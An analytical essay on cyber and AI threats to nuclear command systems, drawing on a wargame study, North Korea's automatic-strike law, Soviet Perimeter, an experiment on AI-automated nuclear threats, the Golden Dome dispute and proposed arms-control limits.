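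Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. A session took about three hours. Teams chose from 16 actions, wrote a plan for each scenario and answered surveys. They did not play against another team or learn what their plans would have caused.

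The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had an exploit, which let them attack Other State's nuclear command network. Others had a vulnerability, which let Other State attack theirs. A third group had both, and a control group had neither. The briefing said that the exploit had a high probability of success and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. It described the vulnerability in nearly the same words.

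| Result | Exploit only | Both | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alert, first scenario | 41 percent | 38 percent | 28 percent | 28 percent |
| Use of the exploit, first scenario | 45 percent | About half as often | – | – |
| Use of the exploit, second scenario | 82 percent | 92 percent | – | – |
| Use of nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21 percent | 11 percent | 0 | 0 |

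No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81 percent of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert, and the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

The vulnerability did not lead teams to fire first. Among players on teams with only a vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. One player reported doubting whether the team's nuclear deterrent was real. No written plan gave fear of a cyber attack as a reason for using nuclear weapons. However, some vulnerable teams gave launch authority to lower commanders or to machines, which creates other dangers.

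The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote explicitly about counterforce. Twenty planned to carry it out with a cyber attack on the command network, and another 19 combined that attack with others, such as air strikes on the nuclear weapons. The other four planned a physical campaign without a cyber attack, and none of them had received an exploit. The most common reason players gave for using the exploit was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also considered it less escalatory than other options.

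Facing the same threat deterred some teams from using the exploit in the first scenario, but not in the second. In the second scenario, teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability were the most likely to use the exploit, and some said they had to act because their own network was at risk.

### How far the wargame predicts leaders' behaviour

About 9 percent of teams, or at most about ten, used nuclear weapons in the second scenario. If the four groups were similar in size, the difference between 21 and 11 percent is about three teams and could easily be due to chance. The difference between teams with an exploit and teams without one is more convincing. If nine teams used nuclear weapons and half of all teams had exploits, the probability that all nine would come from that half by chance is about 1 in 500.

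Schneider and colleagues attribute the boldness to overconfidence. But players who trusted the exploit did so partly because they had been told in their briefing that it had a high probability of success. The researchers deliberately made it more powerful than any real exploit is likely to be. Teams that received no exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second scenario, just over 30 percent of them included one in their plans anyway, and many made it central.

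The two briefings also presented their information differently. Players read about their own exploit as a fact, whereas the vulnerability came from an intelligence report about what Other State believed it could do. Players might reasonably trust the first more, which could explain part of the gap between the two groups, though it cannot explain the invented exploits.

The experiment supports half of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, since teams with a secret advantage became more aggressive. It could not test the other half, because no team faced an opponent relying on missiles that would not fire. The two states were also equally strong, while the theory predicts the greatest danger between unequal ones. No team discovered an attack in progress, so the restraint of the vulnerable teams is only weak evidence about what a government would do during one.

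Real leaders have different experience from most of the players, and they know that their choices could kill people. This might make them more cautious about nuclear weapons than the players were. It might also make an attack that could keep enemy missiles on the ground even more tempting. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, warn that few people know enough about cyber weapons to design realistic games, which also makes the data less useful. Schechter helped run the experiment, so its designers knew of these problems. The comparison between groups is more trustworthy than any single percentage because all the teams played under the same artificial conditions.

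### The stabilising case for stopping missiles before launch

The CSIS essay on AI and nuclear deterrence suggests that pre-launch attack could be an alternative to ballistic missile defence and could deter escalation. These claims are easier to defend for conventional missiles than for nuclear ones.

One attraction of cyber attacks and jamming is that they give leaders an option between bombing and doing nothing. The June 2019 operation against Iran, whatever it hit, gave President Trump a response that killed nobody. If a conventional missile fails on its launcher with no obvious sign of attack, its owner may blame the engineers and feel no need to retaliate.

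A cyber attack on nuclear forces is more likely to prepare the way for bombing than to replace it. Gartzke and Lindsay cite documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained about a secret American programme, Canopy Wing. The programme reportedly included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. They infer that the United States would not have done this without also striking the Soviet weapons, because an enemy whose communications had been blocked would recover and expect the worst. Similarly, nearly half of the wargame teams that wrote about using a cyber attack for counterforce combined it with other attacks.

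Supporters can also point out that a missile disabled before launch kills nobody. This is a strong argument if war is coming anyway. But if having the option makes leaders take more risks, it could cause additional wars that kill more people than it saves. An option that cut the deaths in a war by 70 percent would still increase expected deaths if it made war more than about 3.3 times as likely. This objection largely doesn't apply to a conventional war that has already begun, as in Iran in 2026.

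Disabling missiles temporarily could give diplomats time to act. This works best if the missiles' owner does not know why they failed, or has little to fear from waiting. A nuclear state that knows an enemy has cut its command links may spend that time trying to restore them and preparing to fire as soon as they work again.

A cyber attack could greatly benefit a state threatened by a small nuclear arsenal, because it might disable several of the few missiles that could hit that state. Gartzke and Lindsay agree that this makes the option very attractive against North Korea. They object that holding a secret exploit as insurance against war makes that war more likely. A disciplined government could, in principle, keep the exploit in reserve and bargain as though it did not exist. The wargame suggests this would be difficult, since most teams used their exploits once the crisis became severe.

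Finally, a government that is unsure whether its missiles will fire might hesitate to launch them or threaten anyone with them. A general reputation for skilled hacking may be enough to create this doubt, without the attacker revealing a flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States gained some of this reputation from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA, although American officials wanted neither.

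The wargame supports the optimists over Lewis and Unal on this point, since players who doubted their weapons mostly became more cautious. Doubt mainly discourages aggression by a state with only conventional missiles. But in a nuclear state it also weakens deterrence, because an enemy that knows the state doubts its ability to retaliate has less reason to fear attacking it.

### What AI changes

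AI could weaken the secrecy problem by finding many flaws where an attacker used to have one. A government that has only one flaw to exploit loses it by demonstrating it, but a government with five can reveal one as a warning and keep four. If each of those four has an independent 50 percent chance of surviving the repairs that follow, the chance that at least one still works is 94 percent. Cyber threats would then be more believable, giving the target a reason to back down before a war.

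However, the target can use AI to search for the other four flaws, and one broad repair might remove them all. The attacker also needs access to exploit each flaw, which AI does not guarantee. If defenders scan their software with a better model every few months, an attacker who holds a useful flaw during one crisis cannot count on still having it in the next. That would increase the temptation to use it immediately.

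AI could either shorten or lengthen the time leaders have to make decisions in a crisis. Horowitz describes a fear that conventional wars fought with AI could move so fast that leaders would lose before they had time to decide about nuclear weapons. That fear could push states towards launch on warning. But quicker analysis of warnings could also give leaders back some of that time.

Unjustified confidence is the more immediate problem. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and to judge it accurately only with experience. He cites experiments in which people monitoring a system with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer did worse than people without one. Those with the computer missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice even when other evidence showed it was wrong.

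In the crisis between A and B, a small error of this kind could decide the outcome. Suppose an AI system estimates that A's cyber attack has a 99.5 percent chance of working, when the true figure is 90 percent. If A's leaders rely on that estimate, they will value standing firm against a firm B at about 0.5, when it is really worth −9.1. The system may have based its estimate on an incomplete copy of B's network, and A's leaders would have no safe way to check the estimate.

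AI may help a defender find an intruder sooner, trace the code and work out what it can do. It does much less to reveal the intruder's intent, because the same code may be used for spying now and for an attack later, and the government that planted it may not yet have decided how to use it.

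## How threatened states respond and what limits have been proposed

A government that fears its missiles could be disabled can start protecting them before it knows what an intruder intends. Repairing networks and hiding launchers let its leaders wait before retaliating, which makes both sides safer. But preparing to launch sooner, or with less human control, leaves people less chance to stop a mistaken launch.

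### Repairs, variety and isolation

A state that uses AI to find and repair flaws in its own missile systems threatens nobody, because its rivals already had to assume that the missiles worked. Repairs take engineers' time, and a bad update could disable the launchers. Repairs can also shut out a rival that was reading the network and may have learned from it that no attack was coming. Removing that reassurance during a crisis is dangerous, so repairs are safest in quiet periods.

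Running different software on different launchers protects some of them from any one flaw, but the owner must buy, test and maintain each version. Suppose any launch program has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that the enemy can use. If all launchers run one program, the chance of losing them all is 10 percent. If half run a second, unrelated program, that chance falls to 1 percent, but the chance of losing at least half rises from 10 to 19 percent. A nuclear state that needs only a few surviving launchers should accept this trade, but an army that wants to fire every conventional missile might not.

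Isolating launchers from outside networks also poses no threat to other states, but *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points out that Stuxnet got into Iran's enrichment plant despite such isolation. Isolation also slows repairs, because staff have to carry every update to the launcher by hand.

### More launchers, decoys and patrols

North Korea is building more nuclear weapons and launchers. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, gives an estimate of 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026 and enough new material for 7 to 18 more a year. At that rate, North Korea would have 123 to 262 weapons by mid-2035. In February 2026 it rolled out 50 nuclear-capable launchers for 600 mm rockets, according to Robert Kelly, a specialist on North Korea at Pusan National University.

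Suppose an attack has a 95 percent chance of disabling each launcher, independently of the others. Adding 50 launchers to a force of ten then cuts the chance of disabling them all from 60 to 5 percent. This makes a disarming strike less tempting, but neighbouring states see 50 more weapons aimed at them and may build more of their own.

China's new silos, which number more than 350, can work partly as decoys. If only 100 held missiles and an attacker could not tell which, firing two warheads at each silo would take more than 700 warheads instead of 200. Empty silos do not add to the risk of accidental launch, but a rival that cannot tell which silos are empty may assume they are all full and expand its own arsenal to match.

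Keeping a few mobile launchers on patrol in peacetime makes it much harder for an attacker to destroy the whole force. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten garrisons has a 60 percent chance of destroying them all. If five launchers are also always on patrol, and the attacker has a 30 percent chance of finding and destroying each, the chance of destroying every garrison and launcher drops to about 0.15 percent. Patrols wear out vehicles, expose nuclear warheads to road accidents and theft, and leave crews dependent on radio. However, the owner no longer has to rush its launchers out of garrison in a crisis, which a rival could mistake for preparation to attack.

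### Launch on warning

China's silo-based missiles would be less vulnerable if China could launch them before the attacking warheads arrived. Its new satellites and large radars could eventually give it enough warning to do so. An attacker would then have to expect retaliation even from silos it was certain to destroy.

A state that adopts launch on warning runs some risk of accidental nuclear war every year, even in peacetime. Suppose its sensors produce one serious false alarm every ten years, and its leaders have a 2 percent chance of launching missiles in response. The risk is then 0.2 percent a year, or nearly 10 percent over 50 years.

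Launch on warning is a poor response to cyber attack. It protects against incoming missiles only if the sensors, computers and command links all work in the few minutes available, and a cyber attacker would try to disrupt them. A state worried about hacking gains more from forces that can wait for the network to recover.

### North Korea's nuclear law

An enemy might stop North Korea's missiles by killing Kim Jong Un or cutting him off from his forces. A law of 8 September 2022 gives him "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons, but it also says that if an attack endangers the nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a message that killing the leadership would not prevent retaliation.

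The wording is broad enough that a cyber attack that only cut Kim's links to the missile force might meet the condition, even without his death or a nuclear explosion. An attack intended to prevent a North Korean missile launch could therefore cause one.

38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) compares the ways in which Kim could arrange for launches without him.

| Arrangement | What happens if Kim is dead or out of contact | Main danger |
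|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out an order he prepared earlier | Nobody reconsiders the order |
| Devolution | A named successor decides | The successor may not retaliate, or may become a rival to Kim beforehand |
| Delegation | Officers settle the details of a strike he has already ordered | He may order it too early, or die before he does |
| Pre-delegation | Officers may fire if certain conditions hold | They may misjudge events they cannot see |
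| Hybrid | Officers control short-range weapons, while long-range ones stay under his strict authority | A smaller number of units can make that misjudgement |

38 North considered North Korea's 2022 law closest to the automatic model. An "automatic" launch may still involve people, since the law also mentions an organisation that assists Kim from making a decision to carrying it out. The most likely arrangement is a prepared order that officers would carry out. No public evidence shows that a computer could fire the missiles.

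North Korea's constitution now also lets Kim delegate authority to use nuclear forces, according to the Institute for the Study of War's translation of Article 89. *38 North's Quick Take* (2026) describes this authority as covering a nuclear counterstrike. Parliament amended the constitution in March 2026, and the text appeared online in November, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026). The amendment came 23 days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran by killing its supreme leader. That may have strengthened the case for the amendment, but Kim's fear of such an attack was already clear in 2022.

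Fox News reported an automatic-strike clause as part of the 2026 revision, but the sentence it quoted is nearly identical to one in the 2022 law, so the report is weak evidence of a new policy.

Kelly argues that battlefield nuclear weapons such as the 600 mm rockets push Kim towards delegating launch authority, because isolated units may not be able to wait for his order. Researchers at the National Defense University, an American military college, think North Korea may be moving towards the hybrid model but call the evidence "murky at best". Kim has replaced his senior commanders unusually often, which suggests he would be reluctant to trust them with nuclear weapons.

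Having more missile units makes a force harder to disable, but delegating launch authority to them also makes a mistaken launch more likely. If every unit has the authority and the means to fire, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so mistakenly during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 1 percent with 10 units and about 6 percent with 60. Locks that need a code from headquarters would reduce this risk, but an attacker could then prevent a launch by blocking the code.

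Delegation is not peculiar to dictatorships. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Perimeter system had narrower conditions than North Korea's law. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, someone first had to switch it on, and it then checked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it detected one, it tested its link to the leadership. If the link no longer worked, the system passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

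APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, from a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, says instead that Perimeter launches a special missile by itself, and that this missile radios firing orders to the surviving forces. The two accounts may partly describe different stages, in which the officer decides and the missile then carries the order. But they differ on whether a person could stop the system.

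Requiring both an explosion and a failed link makes an accidental launch much less likely. Suppose that each day the sensors have a 1 in 100,000 chance of falsely reporting an explosion, and the link has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the faults are independent, both happen on the same day once in 100 million days on average. But if an enemy cuts the link, a sensor error alone is enough to meet both conditions, and the daily risk returns to 1 in 100,000 unless the officer refuses to fire.

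The best argument for automated retaliation is that a president who knows it will follow even if the capital is destroyed has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response based on AI because newer weapons leave so little time to react.

Schwartz and Horowitz set out the case against removing people from nuclear decisions. In the 1983 false alarm, the Soviet officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the computer's warning false and did not pass it up the chain of command. A program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike, had no such check. Soviet officials fed it mostly information that confirmed their fears, and its biased results contributed to their alarm over a NATO exercise that year. A modern AI system would have the same weakness if its builders trained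 it on their own suspicions, and there is little real data on nuclear war to correct the bias.

### An experiment on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague public warning from President Putin telling NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, and then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version Putin kept control, and in the other an AI system would launch as soon as Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack.

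The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the first run, the automated version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They left that sentence out of the later two runs, which made the versions more alike. Each member of the public read only one explicit threat, while the Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

| Effect of automation, compared with the other explicit threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
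|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12 points | Higher | No clear change |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up 13 points | Higher | No clear change |

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first study, 35 percent of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, compared with 56 percent if NATO defied an explicit threat. Support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 percent. MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose only from 34 percent after the vague warning to 39 percent after either explicit threat.

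The results on automation are suggestive but inconsistent. Automation made the public more likely to believe the threat, but it reduced their support for defying it only in the first study. Among MPs, it reduced support for defiance but did not make the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have found it easier to justify backing down. The 9-point difference amounts to about ten MPs, and reading both versions may have encouraged the MPs to give different answers.

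Participants also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government could not easily prove this, and an enemy confident in its hackers might expect to disable the automatic system along with the launchers. The threat in the experiment was also meant to protect a conquest. A threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own nuclear forces is already more believable, so automation might add less. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, and their results give no reason to expect it to deter a secret cyber attack.

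### The Russian and Chinese objection to Golden Dome

Russia and China object to pre-launch attack as half of a plan to disarm them. Their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and dated 8 May, calls Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and says it encourages the "left-of-launch defeat" of missiles and their supporting infrastructure. The two governments describe a scenario in which precise conventional weapons, perhaps combined with nuclear ones, destroy most of a country's missiles, and American defences then intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike".

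Liang (2025) points out in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* that this criticism was much more specific than the brief complaint about missile defence that China and Russia made in 2019. They repeated it in May 2026, objecting to a system that would destroy missiles "at all stages of their flight and before they are launched" (quoted in The Standard, *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*). President Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed only days earlier to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the South China Morning Post.

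The United States answers that the missile threat is real and growing. In *Statement by Honorable Marc J. Berkowitz* (2026), the Pentagon's head of space policy told Congress that Golden Dome is an "essential and pragmatic response" to that threat. He said that existing defences could do little against hypersonic weapons, advanced cruise missiles or a large ballistic missile attack. He also argued that protecting American retaliatory forces would give an enemy less reason to strike first. An American intelligence assessment quoted in CBS News' *China says Trump's "Golden Dome" missile defense plan increases risk* found that existing ICBMs could hit any part of the United States.

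Berkowitz is right about the threat, but his statement does not address Russia and China's objection to combining interceptors with attacks before launch. He described interceptors for every phase of flight but did not mention such attacks.

Their complaint is also selective. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* notes that China has tested a system that could deliver a weapon from partial orbit, and that Russia reportedly plans to put a nuclear weapon in space. China's nuclear build-up began before Golden Dome, but CSIS expects Chinese leaders to treat the American project as proof that the build-up was right, and to continue it with more missiles and hypersonic weapons.

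Russian analysts place their hopes in Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a long-range torpedo, both of which could avoid interceptors built for ballistic missiles. These weapons offer less protection against pre-launch attack, because each still needs a launcher, working electronics and an order to fire.

### Proposed limits

Inspectors cannot count cyber weapons as they can missiles, because an exploit can be stored on a laptop and copied easily. Showing an exploit to an inspector would also let the target repair the flaw. The table lists the main proposals for limiting the danger and how well compliance with each could be verified.

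| Proposal | Supporters | Position in late 2026 | Could others verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cyber attacks on nuclear command systems | Some specialists, including Richard Danzig and James Acton | No public agreement among the major nuclear powers | Hardly; a violation may stay hidden |
| Separate nuclear and conventional networks | Specialists concerned about entanglement | Left to each state | Partly; satellites and bases are visible, but software is not |
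| Human control over nuclear use | The United States, Britain, France and China | Political commitments without inspections | No |
| Crisis hotlines | Many governments | Some in place, others unused | Yes, by calling |
| American laws on military AI | Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin | Bills introduced; no report of passage | By Congress, but not by foreign states |

Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that the United States, Russia and China agree to keep out of one another's nuclear command networks. In their joint statement, Russia and China condemn American plans but do not offer such an agreement. India and Pakistan set a narrower precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to physically attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of these installations every January. A similar list of secret command centres and networks would help an attacker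 if an agreement to keep out of them failed.

A pledge not to attack missile networks would still permit spying on them, and spying looks the same as preparing an attack until the last moment. Pledging not to intrude at all would be clearer, but it could make the discovery of an intrusion more frightening, because leaders who trusted the pledge would no longer expect even spying. The pledge would still be worthwhile if it prevented enough intrusions, but nobody could measure how many it had prevented.

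A state can separate its nuclear and conventional communications networks without trusting its rivals, because doing so protects its own nuclear links in a conventional war. Separation requires paying for duplicate satellites, cables and staff. It also reveals which links are purely nuclear, which helps an enemy destroy them as much as avoid them.

Schwartz and Horowitz list four of the five recognised nuclear powers, all but Russia, as having made commitments to limit AI or automation in nuclear command. A 2022 North Korean law instead calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The commitments would be hard to verify, because an inspector who saw a person at the launch console could not tell whether software could bypass that person or whether the person had time to question a warning. They also cover only the decision to use nuclear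 weapons, so states remain free to use AI to find an enemy's launchers or hack its command links.

Hotlines are the easiest measure to check and the least demanding. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war, and that wording fits a modern cyber intrusion well. But a government preparing to attack would deny it, so a denial alone is weak evidence. A call is more useful when it conveys something the other side can check, such as the time and direction of a planned rocket test. Hotlines also require both sides to answer. North Korea stopped taking South Korea's routine calls in April 2023, and Kim said in February 2026 that his country had "absolutely no business dealing with South Korea".

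Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would require a person in the loop for AI targeting and control systems, according to The New Republic. Slotkin's bill would ban the use of AI in a nuclear first strike. The magazine calls such bills "tepid" and says Gillibrand's would mostly require what already exists. This criticism undervalues legislation, because a president can change a policy alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. Congress could also send auditors with security clearances to check compliance, which no foreign government could do. But as The New Republic describes them, neither bill would stop the United States from using cyber attacks or conventional weapons against another country's nuclear launchers.
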